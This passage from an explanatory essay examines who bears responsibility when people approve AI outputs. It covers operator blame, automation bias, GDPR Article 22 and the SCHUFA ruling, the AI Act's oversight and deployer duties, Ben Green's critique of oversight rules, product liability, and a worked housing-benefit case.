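### The case for blaming the last person to act

Blaming the person who made the final decision is often justified. A radiologist can see the patient's scan, which the AI's developers have never seen, and is trained and paid to find what the software misses. Many participants in Beckers and colleagues' study pointed out that a driver who chooses to use a partly automated car accepts a duty to supervise it.

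Operators may also stay more careful when it is clear who is responsible. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes the danger of *responsibility diffusion*, in which doctors check the AI's advice less thoroughly because many others are involved and they feel less accountable. Patients interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted an identifiable doctor to answer for each decision. The doctors accepted this, but pointed out that they did not control how the AI worked.

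For blame to encourage care, however, careful people must receive less of it than careless ones. The second radiology experiment met this condition, because jurors were much more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice. The driving experiment met it poorly, because Robyn was still held mainly responsible even after paying full attention to the road. A driver who expects to be blamed either way has less reason to stay alert. Blame also does little to prevent daydreaming, because people don't choose to daydream.

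People can blame the operator and still hold others responsible, as with Vasquez and Uber. Jurors could find a radiologist negligent for dismissing a clear warning and also find the hospital negligent if it had allowed too little time to examine the scan.

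## European law on human oversight and liability

Jurors assign responsibility after harm occurs, but European legislators have also set out in advance what developers and deployers must do for the people a system affects and for the operators who approve its output. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, and the revised Product Liability Directive determines when a manufacturer must pay for injuries.

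### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This amounts to a ban, so it applies even if the person doesn't object. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view, and contest the result.

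The bank in the invented loan example would need one of these exceptions to automatically refuse applicants who score above 30%. The nurse scored 27%, so her file went to a loan officer. Article 22 may still apply to her case, despite the loan officer's involvement, because of a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

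The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could already count as an automated decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges answered that it does if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. They checked three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its recitals use it broadly, and the judges held that it can include the calculation of a credit score.
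2. **It must be based solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by itself. Once the score counts as the decision, a bank employee who acts on it later makes no difference.
3. **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied for a loan, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Two companies could thus have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

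The ruling left the legality of SCHUFA's scores to the Wiesbaden court, which had to determine whether German law validly authorised them. That court doubted that it did, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores but not their production.

The outcome depended on the factual finding about how lenders behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out. The CJEU gave no percentage above which a company draws "strongly" on a score. Officers whose decisions often agree with the score may not be relying on it, so a bank could test for reliance by withholding the score from some of them, as Dane County did with its judges.

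It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to a bank that produces its own scores. The judges were worried about a gap in protection that arises when one company produces the score and another uses it, whereas a single bank can explain both the score and the refusal. But if the bank's officers nearly always follow the score, an applicant can still argue that the officers' signatures don't make the decision a human one.

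In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the software had used the customer's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

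An explanation of this kind would help the nurse. If the bank told her that her risk would have been 18% with "permanent" in the contract field, she would immediately see what had gone wrong.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act calls the developer a *provider*. It also uses "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and distributors, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In this section, "operator" still means the person who makes the choice.

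The oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing people for loans, jobs, public benefits or their risk of becoming victims of crime. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Self-driving cars fall under separate vehicle rules, and ordinary coding agents are usually not high-risk, so the oversight duties would not directly cover cases like the Austin school bus or the AWS outage.

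Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
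- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely, for example with a stop button

In Spain, officers may raise the risk level VioGén assigns but not lower it. If VioGén counted as a high-risk AI system, its designers would have to reconcile that rule with the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to override the output, which could be difficult. They could argue that the Act requires only what is appropriate, and that a one-way override protects women from an officer who underestimates the danger.

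*Article 14 human oversight* requires an extra check for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The second check adds less if both people look at the same blurred photograph. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the check where people need it most.

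Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified each match.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A bank that gives its loan officer three minutes per file and makes a manager countersign every override would struggle to show that the officer has enough support or authority.

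Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, manage the input data they control, and report risks and incidents. They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many companies treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who reviews the output, what they may decide, when they must intervene, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

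### Which duties apply and when

The high-risk rules should have started to apply on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published a law postponing them, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | In force since May 2018 |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
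| Oversight, logging and deployer duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Unchanged older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The AI literacy rule originally required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support this knowledge, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

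Private organisations may avoid the high-risk duties for much longer. These duties apply to a system already on the market by the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A developer who lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without meeting them. Banks that use the system would not have to meet the Act's oversight duties either, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still protect applicants.

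### The automation-bias clause

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. To their knowledge, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why it names only this one, even though people can also distrust accurate software.

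Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the Act explicitly gives the duty to address automation bias to developers, while much of the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and whether anyone holds the reviewer to account. They argue that deployers must also address automation bias because Article 26 requires them to provide the "necessary" training and support. This interpretation is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias, so a deployer could dispute it.

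They also fear that developers will just put a warning in the manual. A loan officer can know all about automation bias and still have only three minutes to check a file. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so an ineffective warning should not satisfy it. However, a developer who makes reviewers too suspicious may lead them to overturn more correct outputs. The added suspicion protects the developer against an accusation of automation bias, but these mistakes harm the deployer and the people affected.

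A breach would be hard to prove because a person's awareness can't be observed directly, and a single bad approval could be an ordinary mistake. Researchers usually need many decisions, and often an experiment, to detect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will rely mainly on experts, who could examine the reviewer's working conditions and the time stamps in the logs. If an officer approved 200 refusals in ten seconds each, an expert could reasonably doubt that she had read them.

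The correct decision is also sometimes unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose developer considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest rate. The system selects four men and three women from an employer's ten male and ten female applicants. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the developer's test, although one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts this result may be showing automation bias or may have good reasons to think the selection was fair.

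Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act may leave a further gap, because it lets a developer decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk. A system that only "supports" a human decision may still produce advice that people follow automatically. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, so it is unlikely to exempt most software that scores loan or benefit applicants. Developers who use the exception must document their reasons, and regulators can ask to see them.

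Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to require developers and deployers to keep up with research on how people work with AI. The 2026 amendments are a small step towards this, requiring the Commission to issue guidelines on deployers' duties as well as developers'.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do what the policies expect of them, when research suggests that they generally cannot.

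Green concludes that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems and let the organisations behind them avoid responsibility. For example, a benefits agency might want to buy software that often misjudges people with irregular incomes. Without an oversight rule, it might have to fix the software or do without it. The rule lets it promise that a caseworker will check every case, and officials may then approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. When the caseworker misses an error, the agency and the developer can blame her.

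He proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any planned human review works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

The economist Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

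Supporters of the AI Act can reply that human review is only one of its safeguards. Developers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check the quality of their training data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, even if someone will check the system's output. Article 26 puts the duty to organise oversight on the deployer, not on the caseworker. Article 27 requires public authorities to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before they first use it and describe how they will oversee it.

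This answers much of Green's argument about blame, at least on paper, but it is a weaker answer to his argument about evidence. The Act does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers catch, and the authority can start using the system without anyone approving its assessment. Reviewers' performance also varies greatly between settings, as the experiments on judges and students showed, so a deployer cannot assume that its own staff will do well.

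Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button and a training course exist, which is the kind of reassurance Green warns about. A regulator would address his objection much better by planting known errors and counting how many the staff catch.

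### Who pays for harm

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

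The directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. In very complex cases, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal role may only have to show that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

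A claimant could use a breach of the AI Act to invoke the presumption about safety requirements. Suppose a hospital's AI misses a brain bleed, and its screen hides information that would have helped the radiologist notice it. If this breached Article 14, the patient could argue that the court should presume a defect. But the Act's duties for medical devices do not apply until August 2028, so until then patients must rely on other safety laws or different evidence.

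If a defective product and its operator's mistake together injure someone else, the victim can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, as under the 1985 law. In a similar case in Europe, a bystander could therefore claim the full amount from Tesla, not just the 33% share assigned by the Florida jury, if the car was defective. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the driver under national law.

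The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves, so the nurse could not use it to claim compensation for a wrongly refused loan.

It is also aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a victim who wants compensation from a deployer usually has to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make this easier. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it has since withdrawn it.

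Its withdrawal may matter less for human-reviewed decisions than for fully automated ones. The proposal's recitals excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person then caused the harm, on the grounds that victims could trace the damage to that person. Victims in those cases would still have had to prove fault in the usual way, even if the system's poor design had contributed to the person's mistake.

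### One benefits decision

Suppose a city starts using an AI system in March 2028 to review housing benefits. The high-risk rules apply because the developer first sold the system that January and it profiles claimants. Marta, a cleaner, receives €500 a month in housing benefit. When her employer pays her €3,000 in overdue wages, the software wrongly treats this as her regular monthly income and recommends stopping her benefit. A caseworker with four minutes per file sees only "income above limit" and accepts the recommendation.

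Marta appeals and wins after five months. By then she has missed €2,500 in payments and fallen behind on her rent, and a doctor has diagnosed her with depression.

| Who | Before the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make errors detectable and the output easy to override; build in logs; explain known weaknesses | Correct the fault; compensate Marta for the depression if a defect caused it |
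| City | Assess the risks to people's rights; give caseworkers training, authority and support; check the data it controls; tell Marta that it uses AI | Repay the €2,500; keep the logs; explain the decision and let a person reconsider it |
| Caseworker | Apply benefits law and follow the duties of her job | Answer for carelessness under employment or administrative law |

The AI Act gives the caseworker no duties of her own. She should have asked about a sudden jump in income if she could see it, but her screen didn't show the monthly figures, and the city had given her too little time to look them up. If the developer knew that its software misread late wages and didn't warn the city, the developer is more at fault than she is.

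Article 22 of the GDPR could also apply. If the city's caseworkers almost always accept a recommendation to stop payments, Marta can argue that the software made the decision. If she is right, the city would need a law that authorises automated benefit decisions and provides safeguards. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that meeting the AI Act's oversight duties does not settle whether Article 22 applies, because that depends on how much the whole process relied on the automated result. An authority could therefore train its staff as the AI Act requires and still make an automated decision that is unlawful under the GDPR.

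The Product Liability Directive could cover the depression, but not the lost benefit payments. Marta should recover those through her appeal. If the city broke the GDPR, she could also claim compensation from the city for any financial loss and distress she can show the breach caused. A regulator could fine the developer for breaching its AI Act duties, but each country decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities such as the city.

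The logs may be Marta's best evidence of how long the caseworker spent on her file. If her appeal had taken nine months and the city had kept logs for only six, the logs would have been gone before the appeal ended. The law requires the city to keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, so the city should keep them at least until the time for appeals has passed.

If the city had instead started using the system in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, the developer and the city would not have had to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties until August 2030. Marta could still have appealed and relied on the GDPR, but neither an appeal nor the GDPR would have guaranteed that the caseworker had the training, authority and support to notice the mistake.
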